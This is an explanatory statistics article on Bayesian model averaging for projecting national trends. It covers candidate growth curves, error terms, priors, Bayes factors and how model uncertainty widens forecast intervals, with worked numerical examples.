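# Bayesian model averaging for projecting national trends when the growth model is uncertain

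## What is averaged, and why a single growth curve is not enough

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines forecasts from several statistical models, weighting each by the probability that the model is correct given the data. The method is useful when the data support more than one model. Data on national trends often do, because the series are short. Kaplan, Jude and colleagues (2025), in *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress*, used five rounds of international test results, from 2009 to 2022, to estimate how fast 53 countries were moving towards a United Nations goal for reading and mathematics.

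Many curves fit a series of that length. For example, an invented index stands at about 100 in year 0 and about 120 in year 8. A straight line through those points rises by 2.5 a year, and an exponential grows by 2.3 percent a year. A levelling curve climbs faster at first, then slows towards a ceiling, set here at 160.

| Year | Levelling curve | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 111.0 | 110.0 | 109.5 |
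| 8 (last observation) | 120.0 | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| 12 | 127.3 | 130.0 | 131.5 |
| 30 | 146.9 | 175.0 | 198.1 |

Within the observed period, the three curves never differ by more than 1.5 points, and a measurement error of a point or two hides the difference. By year 30, the highest projection exceeds the lowest by 51 points.

Analysts usually pick the curve that fits best and report a forecast interval around it. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, divides a model into its structure (here, the shape of the curve and the behaviour of the errors around it) and its parameters (the numbers that specify one curve of that shape). He observes that analysts routinely allow for uncertainty about the parameters but then act as if they knew the structure was correct.

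### Forecasting with one model

The straight-line model can illustrate the basic Bayesian terms. Its parameters are the starting level, the yearly rise and the typical size of the errors. A *prior distribution* describes how probable different values of these parameters are before the analyst sees the series. An analyst might think, for instance, that the yearly rise is probably between 0 and 5. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed series under the model for particular parameter values. For the index above, it is high at a rise of 2.5 and very low at a rise of 4. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the *posterior distribution*, which describes how probable different parameter values are given the data.

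Each setting of the parameters implies a probability distribution for the value in year 30. The forecast is the *predictive distribution*, which is the average of these distributions weighted by the posterior. Its spread reflects the random errors and uncertainty about the slope, but not uncertainty about whether the series follows a line at all.

### The three formulas

BMA repeats the same operation one level up, with whole models in the place of parameter values. Each candidate growth model is one fully specified account of how the series changes over time, including its error term and its priors. Write D for the observed series, y for a future value and M₁, M₂ and so on for the candidates; a vertical bar reads "given". Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, set out the calculation in three steps, beginning with the mixture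 forecast:

p(y | D) = Σₖ wₖ · p(y | D, Mₖ)

The weight wₖ is the posterior model probability. It is proportional to the prior model probability p(Mₖ), the probability the analyst gives the model before seeing the data, times a term for how well the model predicted the data. Dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the weights add to one:

wₖ = p(Mₖ) · p(D | Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(Mⱼ) · p(D | Mⱼ)

That last term, p(D | Mₖ), is the *marginal likelihood*. With θₖ standing for the parameters of model k, it is an integral over their prior:

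p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θₖ, Mₖ) · p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

The integral averages the likelihood over every setting of the parameters, giving more weight to settings that the prior favours. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that this is integration, not maximisation, and that the result is the probability of the observed data "calculated before any data became available". A few simple models allow an exact answer, and the rest need an approximation.

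The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. Multiplying the prior odds between two models by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Suppose the line and the levelling curve each have a prior probability of one half, and their marginal likelihoods are 0.003 and 0.002. The Bayes factor is then 1.5 in favour of the line, and the posterior weights are 0.6 and 0.4. On the scale Kass and Raftery recommend, a factor below 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", and evidence is strong only above 20. With equal priors, the weaker model's weight is a quarter at a factor of 3 and about 5 percent at a factor of 20.

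All these probabilities depend on the assumption that one of the candidate models generated the series. Analysts who reject that assumption can set the weights in other ways.

### Why flexible curves lose weight

A curve with extra parameters can fit the data more closely than the simpler curve it extends, so choosing by best fit alone selects the most flexible model. The marginal likelihood penalizes this flexibility because each model has a total probability of one to spread over all the series that might have occurred. A flexible model can produce many different series, so it spreads its probability thinly and leaves less for the series that did occur.

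MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, works through this for the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits it perfectly, and so does a cubic rule that computes each number from the one before, using three fractions as coefficients. The next two numbers are 15 and 19 under "add 4", and −19.9 and 1043.8 under the cubic rule. For "add 4", MacKay lets the first number and the added number be any integer from −50 to 50, so each has 101 possible values. Only one pair of values produces the sequence, so the rule's marginal likelihood is 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. The cubic rule needs a first number and three fractions, each with 101 possible numerators and 50 possible denominators, and its marginal likelihood is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are about forty million to one in favor of "add 4", although the two rules fit equally well and began with equal prior probabilities.

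For a model with a single parameter, MacKay gives an approximation that makes the penalty visible:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

MacKay calls the fraction the Occam factor. If the prior allows a parameter a range of 10 units and the data narrow that to half a unit, the factor is 0.05, and the parameter has to raise the best-fit likelihood twentyfold to offset it. If the prior range is 100 units instead, the factor falls to 0.005, even though the fitted curve and its forecast hardly change. MacKay grants that the forty million depends on the ranges he chose. No reasonable change to those ranges would alter which model is favored in his example, but a modest change could do so for two growth curves with a Bayes factor of 1.5.

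### How the variance splits

Mixing forecasts changes their spread as well as their centre. Let candidate k forecast y with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². The mean of the mixture is μ = Σₖ wₖμₖ. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, and the average of y² under candidate k is σₖ² + μₖ², so the variance of the mixture is

Σₖ wₖ(σₖ² + μₖ²) − μ² = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

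The first sum on the right is the *within-model variance*, the average of the candidate models' individual variances. The second is the *between-model variance*, which comes from the differences between their central forecasts. An analyst who uses only one curve sets the between-model variance to zero.

For year 30 of the invented index, suppose the line, with weight 0.6, forecasts 175 with a standard deviation of 8, and the levelling curve, with weight 0.4, forecasts 147 with a standard deviation of 12. The mixture's mean is 163.8. The within-model variance is 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 144 = 96, and the between-model variance is 0.6 × 11.2² + 0.4 × 16.8² = 188. The total variance is 284, which gives a standard deviation of about 17, roughly double that of the line alone. The mixture has two peaks, near 175 and near 147, and its mean lies between them, away from the most likely values under either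 model. Intervals therefore have to be computed from the mixture itself, not from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

With two candidate models, the between-model variance is w₁w₂ times the squared difference between their forecasts. In year 12 the forecasts differ by 2.7 points, so this variance is under 2. The choice of curve matters little over a short horizon, but it can outweigh all other sources of uncertainty as the horizon lengthens.

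Draper's real-world example is oil price forecasting. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Its report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. For 1986, the ten forecasts under that scenario average about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper later gave each scenario a probability, from 0.32 for the reference case down to 0.04, kept the ten models at equal weight and added a prediction error to each forecast. The resulting mixture has a variance of 895, of which 354 comes from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario and 178 from prediction error. This forecast is much wider, but its 5th percentile is $20 and its 1st is $14, so it still gave less than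 a 1 percent chance of a price as low as $13.

Draper chose the probabilities and the size of the prediction errors himself, years after the price had fallen, though he reports that other probabilities led to similar conclusions. The exercise is good evidence of how much spread the reference forecast left out, but weaker evidence that a forecaster in 1980 would have arrived at the same mixture.

### Scoring a forecast

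Comparing forecasts requires a measure that rewards both accuracy and a width that matches the actual uncertainty, because a wider forecast is not better in itself. One such measure is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the value that occurred. Higher scores are better, although some writers reverse the sign so that lower is better, including Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006) in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*.

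Suppose the index reaches 175 in year 30, exactly as the line predicted. The line's log score is −3.0 and the mixture's is −3.5. If the index reaches only 150, the line scores −7.9 and the mixture −4.3. Averaging therefore lowers the score by about half a point when the favoured curve, the line, is right, but raises it by about three and a half points when the index falls this far short. The mixture's density is always at least 0.6 times the line's, so its score can never be more than ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, below the line's.

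The log score also gives the marginal likelihood a second meaning. By the rules of probability, the chance of a whole series is the chance of its first value, times the chance of the next given the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms,

ln p(D | Mₖ) = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, Mₖ)

The right-hand side is the model's total log score for predicting each observation from those before it. Kass and Raftery point out that the Bayes factor therefore measures the models' relative success at prediction, even if neither model is true. The weights reflect success at predicting one observation ahead, whereas a projection to year 30 requires predicting much further ahead. The earliest terms in the sum also depend heavily on the priors, because few or no observations precede them.

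### Two meanings of an uncertain growth model

Writers on national trends use BMA for two problems. The first is uncertainty about the shape of the curve over time, which could be a line, an exponential, a levelling curve or something else. The second is uncertainty about which variables, such as income or school spending, predict a country's rate of growth. The formulas are the same for both, but the number of candidate models is very different. An analyst usually writes down a handful of curves by hand, whereas ten possible predictors, each included or excluded, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models.

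Kaplan and colleagues address uncertainty about both the shape of the growth curve and the choice of predictors. They compare a straight line with two latent basis models, in which the data determine where some of the time points fall on the curve. One model frees only 2022, to allow for a drop after the pandemic, and the other frees every round from 2015 onward. They then use BMA to average over choices of national indicators that might predict each country's rate of progress. The comparison of curve shapes is a separate step, not part of the averaging. A projection described as "Bayesian model averaging" can therefore have intervals that leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

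### Where the method came from

The idea of combining models is older than BMA. Sroka and colleagues date its first mention to 1963, its use in economic forecasting to 1969, and the basic scheme of BMA to 1978, the year the economist Edward Leamer's book *Specification Searches* came out. Leamer also co-wrote *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987), a proposal to the US National Science Foundation for research on carrying doubt about the model through to the final decision.

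Model averaging was slow to enter practice because it often meant summing over too many models. Madigan and Raftery wrote in 1991 that nobody was using the standard formulas for the problems they studied, which involved networks of related variables. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ networks of one common type. They proposed discarding any model far less probable than the best one and averaging over the much smaller set that remained. The journal version, Madigan and Raftery (1994), has the same title. Draper's paper followed in 1995, and Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, gathered the methods, examples and software into a tutorial.

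These authors object that the usual practice of choosing a single model, then ignoring the fact that it was chosen, understates uncertainty. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, notes that several models may all look reasonable yet lead to different conclusions, even with a moderately large dataset. Draper describes a 1991 simulation by Adams that strongly supports the objection. Adams applied 114 strategies for building a regression to data in which the outcome had no relation to the predictors. The p-value, the probability of getting a fit at least this good by chance, should have averaged 0.5, but it averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that used a standard procedure to select variables.

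Draper himself was cautious about how much averaging helps. In a comment on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, he discussed their example of patients with liver disease. Among the patients whom BMA placed in the high-risk group, 81 percent died, against 75 percent for a conventional stepwise selection, each figure with a standard error of 5 or 6 points. He called this "hardly a rousing victory" and expected large gains only where observations are few relative to the number of candidate predictors. The liver study had hundreds of patients and about a dozen predictors, whereas a national series may offer five observations for a curve with three or four parameters.

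## Choosing the candidate growth curves and their error terms

The curve in a candidate growth model determines the centre of a projection, and the error term determines much of its width. A series of five or ten observations contains little information about either, so the projection depends heavily on which candidates the analyst includes.

### The usual curves

In the table, t is time in years, a is the level in year 0 (for the straight line, the level of the line) and K is a ceiling. Percentage growth is the yearly rise divided by the current level.

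| Curve | Equation | Growth as the level rises | Long-run projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Same rise every year, so percentage growth falls | Rises by b a year without limit |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(rt) | Constant percentage growth | Rises without limit, in ever larger steps |
| Levelling | y = K − (K − a)·e^(−kt) | Yearly rise shrinks with the remaining gap to K | Approaches K |
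| Logistic | y = K / [1 + ((K − a)/a)·e^(−rt)] | Percentage growth falls in a straight line, to zero at K | Approaches K |
| Gompertz | y = a·exp[(g/β)(1 − e^(−βt))] | Percentage growth shrinks by the same fraction each year | Approaches K = a·e^(g/β) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Yearly rise changes by 2c each year | Accelerates if c is positive, peaks and falls if c is negative |
| Piecewise linear | y = a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ) | Steady rise, with a change of slope in year τ | Continues the last slope |
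| Latent basis | y = a + b·λₜ | Depends on the estimated positions λₜ | Needs an extra assumption |
| Random walk with drift | yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + εₜ | Same average rise from any level | Rises by μ a year from the last observation |

The logistic curve is easiest to understand from its rate of growth:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

When the series is near zero, the bracket is close to one and the series grows at its full rate r. At half the ceiling, percentage growth is r/2, and at the ceiling it is zero. Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth*, fitted nine models to tumours in mice and interpreted the bracket as competition between cells for nutrients or space. As K becomes arbitrarily large, the logistic approaches an exponential (*The modellers' encounter with ecological theory*, 2013).

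*A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (Karim, Bhagat and Bhowmick, 2021) describes the Gompertz curve as an exponential whose growth rate decays over time. Its yearly rise is largest at 37 percent of the ceiling, compared with 50 percent for the logistic, so it starts to slow earlier and approaches the ceiling more gradually. The levelling curve, or confined exponential, slows from the start, so it suits a series that has already passed its period of fastest growth.

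For the invented index, which rises from 100 to 120 in eight years, the height of the ceiling affects the projection more than the choice among these three shapes. With a ceiling of 160, the projections for year 30 are 147 for the levelling curve, 149 for the Gompertz and 150 for the logistic. A logistic with a ceiling of 300 passes through the same two points and reaches 179 in year 30, slightly above the straight line. In year 4, the two logistic curves are less than one point apart.

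A quadratic projection is very sensitive to small errors in the data. If the index is 109.5 in year 4, the quadratic through the three points accelerates and reaches 196 in year 30. If the index is 111.0, the quadratic peaks at 136 in year 24 and falls to 134 by year 30. Higher powers of t make the problem worse. *Deterministic trends* notes that a polynomial with as many coefficients as observations fits any series perfectly.

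Piecewise curves suit long series that pass through distinct periods. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) estimated both the breakpoints and the growth rates for counts of scientific publications going back centuries. Five segments fitted best, and the paper relates them to events such as industrialization and the Second World War. A single exponential gave growth of 4.1 percent a year. A projection from a piecewise curve depends mainly on the last segment, which may contain few observations, and assumes no further break will occur.

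In a latent basis model, the analyst fixes two positions on the curve, for instance λ = 0 for the first round of a survey and λ = 1 for the last, and estimates the others. An estimate of 0.7 for the middle round means that 70 percent of the total change had occurred by then. The data contain no positions for future years, so an analyst projecting national test scores, for example, has to supply a rule for them.

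In the random walk with drift, each year's level is the previous level plus an average rise μ and a random shock ε, so the model has no fixed curve. The estimate of μ is the last observation minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so the observations in the middle do not affect it. For the index, μ is 2.5, the same as the straight line's slope.

### Why early data cannot identify a ceiling

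The logistic differs from the exponential only by the factor 1 − y/K. When y is 5 percent of the ceiling K, this factor is 0.95, so an initial growth rate of 4 percent a year has slowed only to 3.8 percent.

Suppose a series follows a logistic curve from 1 percent of its ceiling to 5 percent, which takes 41 years at this rate. An exponential through the same two end points stays within 0.8 percent of the logistic over that period, a gap that measurement errors of 1 or 2 percent easily hide. An exponential that instead matches the logistic's level and growth at the start is only 2.5 percent too high when the logistic reaches 5 percent of its ceiling, but 89 percent too high when it reaches half.

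*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives a second reason, which applies even to perfect data. The logistic assumes that growth slows in proportion to the level from the start, but a real process might not behave that way. The paper constructs a curve that is exactly exponential up to half its ceiling and slows only after that. No amount of data from the exponential stretch can reveal where the ceiling is. A new technology could follow such a curve if early adopters differ from everyone else, because early sales would contain no information about later buyers. An analyst who fits a logistic to those sales will get an estimate of the ceiling, but it will come from the assumed shape and give "spurious certainty".

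Their simulation shows how much noise matters even when the logistic is correct. They took five observations before the point of fastest growth, added errors with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the ceiling, and estimated the ceiling by Bayesian methods. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 against a true value of 1. When the analyst knew the growth rate, they averaged 1.04. The prior for the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2 and therefore centred on the true value, which makes these averages look more accurate than the data alone would justify. They add that uncertainty in a single trial is far larger.

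Early data are still useful for estimating the initial growth rate. In simulations of logistic growth, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) obtained an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling from early and middle observations. But those observations gave a tighter region for the growth rate and starting level than the same number of observations spread over the whole curve did.

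Errors in estimated ceilings are not symmetric around the true value. Sandberg and colleagues report that early fits tend to place the point of fastest growth close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They cite forecasts of "peak oil", the year when world oil production would start to decline. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted a peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters repeatedly announced an imminent peak while production kept rising.

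In *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data*, Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2020) fitted several curves to the early COVID-19 case counts of 28 countries. The Gompertz curve fitted best, explaining 99.8 percent of the variance on average, but its estimated ceilings were equally implausible, at 0.014 percent of the population for China and 0.33 percent for India.

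A ceiling can also change over time. Karim and colleagues describe a 1969 model of the US population by Turner and others, in which the ceiling grew along a slower logistic curve as housing and food supply improved. Outside knowledge is therefore the main way to deal with uncertainty about the ceiling. Sometimes this knowledge fixes the ceiling, as with a literacy rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Otherwise the analyst has to express it as a prior on the ceiling.

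### Error terms and the width of a forecast

The same curve can have very different error terms. Write uₜ for the distance between the observation and the curve in year t, and let

uₜ = ρ·uₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is a new shock with standard deviation σ. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent, and a bad year has no effect on the next. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the errors are autocorrelated: a recession lowers national income for several years, but income eventually returns to the curve. If ρ is 1, every shock has a permanent effect. With a straight line as the curve, this last case is the random walk with drift.

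Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derive the variance of a forecast h years ahead from T years of data. For a straight line with independent errors, it is approximately

σ²·(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

and for a random walk with drift it is

h·σ²·(1 + h/T)

In the first formula, the 1 comes from the error in the forecast year, and the other terms from uncertainty about the line. In the second, h·σ² comes from h separate shocks, and the rest from uncertainty about the drift.

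The table applies these formulas to 20 years of data, with shocks that have a standard deviation of 2 points, and adds the corresponding calculation for ρ = 0.8. Each entry is the distance from the central forecast to the edge of a 95 percent interval, treating σ and ρ as known.

| Error term | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead, trend known exactly | 10 years ahead, trend estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
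| Independent (ρ = 0) | ±4.3 | ±3.9 | ±5.0 |
| Autocorrelated (ρ = 0.8) | ±4.2 | ±6.5 | ±11.3 |
| Accumulating (ρ = 1) | ±4.0 | ±12.4 | ±15.2 |

The three intervals are almost the same one year ahead, but ten years ahead the widest is three times as wide as the narrowest, even though the expected yearly rise is the same in all three cases. In a real example from *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, two models of visitor numbers both estimate growth of 0.17 million people a year, but the model with accumulating shocks gives much wider intervals.

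The gap narrows for very short series, because uncertainty about the slope then outweighs everything else. With five years of data instead of 20, the ten-year figures are about ±16 for independent errors and ±21 for accumulating shocks.

Choosing the wrong error term can make a growth estimate look much more or less precise than it is. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations with growth of 2.5 percent per period and shocks of 5 percent. When they fitted a straight line with independent errors to a random walk, the reported standard error of the growth rate was 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates varied with a standard deviation of 0.51 points, twelve times as much. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk to a series that followed a straight line, gave a reported standard error about ten times too large.

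Choosing the wrong model affects the accuracy of the central forecast less than it affects the intervals, and here wrongly choosing the random walk does more harm. For a ten-year forecast from 20 years of data, their formulas imply that using the line for a true random walk raises the mean squared error by about 38 percent, while using the random walk for a true line roughly doubles it. For an analyst who cares mainly about intervals with accurate coverage, assuming independent errors is the greater risk, and it also distorts the model weights when the real errors are autocorrelated.

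Short series rarely give a precise estimate of ρ, so it makes sense to include more than one error term among the candidates. Lee and Liu (2000) instead estimate ρ together with the other parameters and average over its posterior in *Bayesian analysis of a general growth curve model with predictions*. They chose autocorrelated errors because earlier studies of biological growth and of new technologies replacing old ones had found strong correlation between time periods.

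The size of the errors can also depend on the level of the series. An additive error stays the same size, such as 2 points every year, while a multiplicative error of 2 percent grows with the series, which is usually more realistic for populations or national income. The choice affects the estimated curve as well as the interval. *Evaluating model fit to determine if logarithmic transformations are necessary in allometry* (2013) fits the same power curve to the metabolic rates of animals in the weasel family under both assumptions. The estimated exponent on body mass is 1.49 with additive errors and 0.74 with multiplicative errors.

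### Measurement error and changes in counting

Part of the year-to-year movement in a national series comes from measurement and not from the trend. Susmann, Alexander and Alkema (2021), in *Temporal models for demographic and global health outcomes in multiple populations*, recommend writing two separate models for this reason. A process model describes how the true value changes, and a data model describes how each observation differs from the true value. For example, the United Nations model of deaths among children under five has the data model

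ln yᵢ = ln η + δᵢ

where yᵢ is one source's figure, η is the true rate for that country and year, and δᵢ is an error. For surveys, the average of δᵢ need not be zero, because a survey may consistently count too few deaths or too many. In Senegal, the available sources often disagree. The United Nations and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute, use different rules for including data and different assumptions, and their estimates of the country's trend diverge.

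Separating measurement errors from real shocks matters for projection because measurement errors do not accumulate. Suppose the true level is constant and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The recorded yearly changes have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If an analyst fits a random walk and treats all of these changes as real shocks, the projection has a standard deviation of 8.9 points after ten years. An analyst can rarely estimate both kinds of error from a short series, but where the statistical office publishes a standard error, the analyst can put it directly into the data model.

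If an office widens its counting definition in year s, the series jumps once, and a model without a term for the jump fits it as growth. Suppose the index has nine yearly observations that rise by 2.5 a year, and a new definition adds 2 points from year 5 onward. A straight line fitted to all nine rises by 2.83 a year, and its projection for year 30 is 9.6 points too high by the old definition. The new definition accounts for only 2 of those points. Adding a step to the curve corrects this. The step equals zero before year s and an estimated constant from then on. Every candidate needs the same step, or a piecewise or latent basis model may gain weight merely because it can absorb the jump.

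A step term is less useful when data sources differ over the whole period. Bornmann and colleagues modelled publication counts from four databases at once, because each covers different years and kinds of document. One of the four, Microsoft Academic, held 212 million records, 77 million of them with no document type. If the databases agree on a change in growth, that is some evidence that the change is real.

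### Percentages and other bounded outcomes

A straight line can project impossible values for an outcome with limits. If the share of children who finish primary school rises from 80 to 90 percent in ten years, a line reaches 100 percent after another ten years and 110 percent after twenty. The usual solution is to model the *logit* of the share p:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds, which here rise from 4 to 9. A straight line on the logit scale multiplies the odds by 2.25 each decade, so they become 20.25 and then 45.6, and the projected shares are 95.3 and 97.9 percent. On the original scale, this is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. The whole predictive distribution also stays between 0 and 100 percent.

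For other limits, the analyst can replace the odds with (y − L)/(U − y), where L is the lower limit and U the upper. The logit is undefined at 0 and 100 percent, so a series that contains either value needs a model of the underlying counts. A ceiling of 100 percent is also an assumption. Use of a health service may level off well below it because some people do not want or need the service.

### Scoring every model on the same scale

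Analysts often fit an exponential by taking the logarithm of the series and fitting a straight line to it. This gives a likelihood for ln y, which is not comparable with a likelihood for y because a probability density is probability per unit, and the two use different units. When y is around 100, an error of 2 points in y is an error of about 0.02 in ln y. A normal density with a standard deviation of 2 peaks at about 0.2, while one with a standard deviation of 0.02 peaks at about 20, so the density is a hundred times higher for almost the same uncertainty.

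The correction is to divide the density of each observation by y, as *Evaluating model fit to determine if logarithmic transformations are necessary in allometry* derives. With z = ln y, the log marginal likelihood on the original scale is

ln p(y | M) = ln p(z | M) − Σ ln yᵢ

For ten observations near 100, the sum of their natural logs is about 10 × 4.605, or 46. Leaving it out multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of the logged model by about 10²⁰, enough to give that model nearly all the weight almost regardless of the data.

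This mistake occurs in practice. In *AIC for lognormal model*, Ripley (2006) answered a user of the statistical software R who was puzzled by some values of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit for which lower is better. The user's linear model had an AIC of 19,760, and the same model with a logged outcome had an AIC of −7,862. Plots showed that the logged model fitted somewhat better, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Ripley replied that the second figure was for the logged data.

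The size of the error depends on the units. If the index starts at 1 instead of 100, the logarithms are close to zero, so the error is small. If the values are near 0.1, the error favours the unlogged model. With the correction, changing the units no longer affects the comparison.

Other transformations have their own corrections. For the logit of a share between 0 and 1, the analyst subtracts Σ ln[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], which adds about 24 to the logit model's log marginal likelihood for ten observations near 0.9. Lee and Liu use a family of power transformations, (y^λ − 1)/λ. The correction for this family is (λ − 1)·Σ ln yᵢ. It is zero at λ = 1, where the transformation only shifts the data, and approaches the correction for logarithms as λ approaches 0. The analyst can also model the original variable without transforming it. *Generalized exponential growth models a bayesian approach* (Migon and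 Gamerman, 1993) puts the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves into a single class of such models.

The models must also predict the same observations. A random walk fitted to yearly changes does not predict the first observation, but a straight line does, so a direct comparison scores the line on one more observation than the random walk. The analyst can either give the random walk a prior for its starting level or leave the first observation out of every model's score.

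### How many candidates to include

Seven curve shapes, three error terms and two scales make 42 combinations. Most would differ too little to affect a projection, and groups of near-duplicates distort the weights. For a series of five to twenty observations, three or four shapes with one or two error terms each are usually enough. Another candidate is worth adding if a subject expert considers it plausible and it would change the long-run projection or the width of the interval.

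Every growth curve should be paired with the same set of error terms. If the levelling curve has autocorrelated errors and the straight line has independent ones, a high weight for the levelling curve may reflect its error term rather than evidence of a ceiling.

It is better to list the candidate curves before looking at their fits than to try many and keep those that fit well, because fit is a poor guide to forecasting. Benzekry and colleagues found that the model with the best fit did not necessarily predict best. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Meade and Islam, who simulated series from known curves and found that measures of fit alone were inadequate for identifying the right curve. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, warns that selecting among a large number of models can overfit the data, though the problem is small with only a few. His advice concerns choosing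 a single model, but dropping curves before averaging is also a form of selection.

At least one candidate should slow towards a ceiling and at least one should not, because averaging can give probability only to futures that some candidate allows. If every curve had a ceiling, the average would repeat the error of the peak-oil forecasts by treating an end to growth as certain and probably dating it too early. If no curve slows, the average can be just as wrong. The exponential curve in the study by Blanco and colleagues, fitted to Portugal's first ten days of COVID-19 data, projected 34 million cases in a country of 10.3 million people, compared with an actual total of 23,683.

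The quadratic projected 24,957 from the same ten days, and the paper recommends it for forecasts about a month ahead. The test favoured it somewhat, because the forecast period in some countries was cut off when the quadratic's fit began to worsen. Even so, the result shows the value of a candidate between the exponential and the curves with ceilings. The tumour study by Benzekry and colleagues includes another such curve, the power law, dy/dt = c·y^γ. With γ between 0 and 1, its percentage growth falls as the level rises, but the level has no limit. It becomes a straight line at γ = 0 and an exponential at γ = 1.

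## Setting priors and computing the weights

A model's weight depends on both its parameter priors and its prior model probability. With five or ten observations, either can change the projection noticeably.

### Why the width of a prior affects the weights

As MacKay's Occam factor implies, a wider prior on a parameter can lower a model's weight even when it hardly changes the estimate. Compare a straight line with a quadratic, which has one extra parameter for curvature. Suppose the estimated curvature x is three standard errors from zero, and the prior on curvature is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ standard errors. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) gives the Bayes factor in favour of the simpler model for a comparison of this kind:

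B = √(1 + τ²) · exp[−½x² · τ²/(1 + τ²)]

The exponential term reflects the evidence against zero curvature and barely changes once τ is large, while the square root keeps growing in proportion to τ. The table applies the formula with x = 3 and equal prior model probabilities.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Estimated curvature, in standard errors | Bayes factor for the quadratic | Weight of the quadratic |
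|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 18 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 8.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 1,000 standard errors changes the estimate by 1 percent but cuts the quadratic's weight from 90 percent to 8 percent. A very narrow prior also lowers the quadratic's weight, because it gives little probability to values near 3 standard errors.

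This is the Jeffreys-Lindley effect, which Harold Jeffreys described in 1939 and Dennis Lindley presented as a paradox in 1957. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, recounts Lindley's version, in which the sample size grows instead of the width of the prior. With 16,818 observations, an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero is just significant at the 5 percent level, yet the posterior probability that the true value is zero is 95 percent. National series are never that long, but Robert points out that the two versions are mathematically equivalent, and it is easy to choose a very wide prior by accident. He sees nothing paradoxical in the result, because an analyst who is completely undecided about the extra parameter has given almost no probability to the values that match the data, and so has no basis for choosing the model that includes that parameter.

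*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that the Bayes factor depends directly on the scale of the prior even in very large samples, which can surprise people who are used to priors mattering less as data accumulate.

When priors for growth curves go wrong, the usual cause is a mismatch of units. Suppose the analyst gives the yearly rise of a straight line a prior standard deviation of 5 points, and the growth rate of an exponential a prior standard deviation of 0.5. For an index near 100, a growth rate of 0.5 means about 50 points a year, so the exponential's prior is ten times as wide. That alone lowers the exponential's marginal likelihood about tenfold. A standard deviation of 0.05 would make the two priors equally wide. A good way to catch such mismatches is to simulate series from each model's priors before fitting the models, and compare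 the changes they imply over a decade.

### Improper priors

An improper prior has infinite total probability. One example is a prior that gives every ceiling from zero to infinity the same density c. Analysts often use such priors for estimation, where c cancels out of the posterior. Liang, Paulo and colleagues (2008) explain in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* that c does not cancel out of the marginal likelihood. A levelling curve with this prior has a marginal likelihood proportional to c, and since c can be any positive number, the curve's weight is undefined.

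Restricting the ceiling to values between zero and a million gives a defined weight, but the weight is still arbitrary, because raising the limit to ten million would divide the odds in favour of the levelling curve by ten.

Improper priors are acceptable for parameters that every model shares, because the same constant then multiplies every marginal likelihood and cancels. In regression, Liang and colleagues use them for the intercept and the error variance, after centring the predictors so the intercept has the same meaning in every model. Growth curves share fewer parameters. The level in year 0 means the same thing in a straight line and an exponential, but a yearly rise in points, a percentage growth rate and a ceiling are different quantities, so each needs a proper prior, one whose total probability is one.

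### Priors from other countries and known limits

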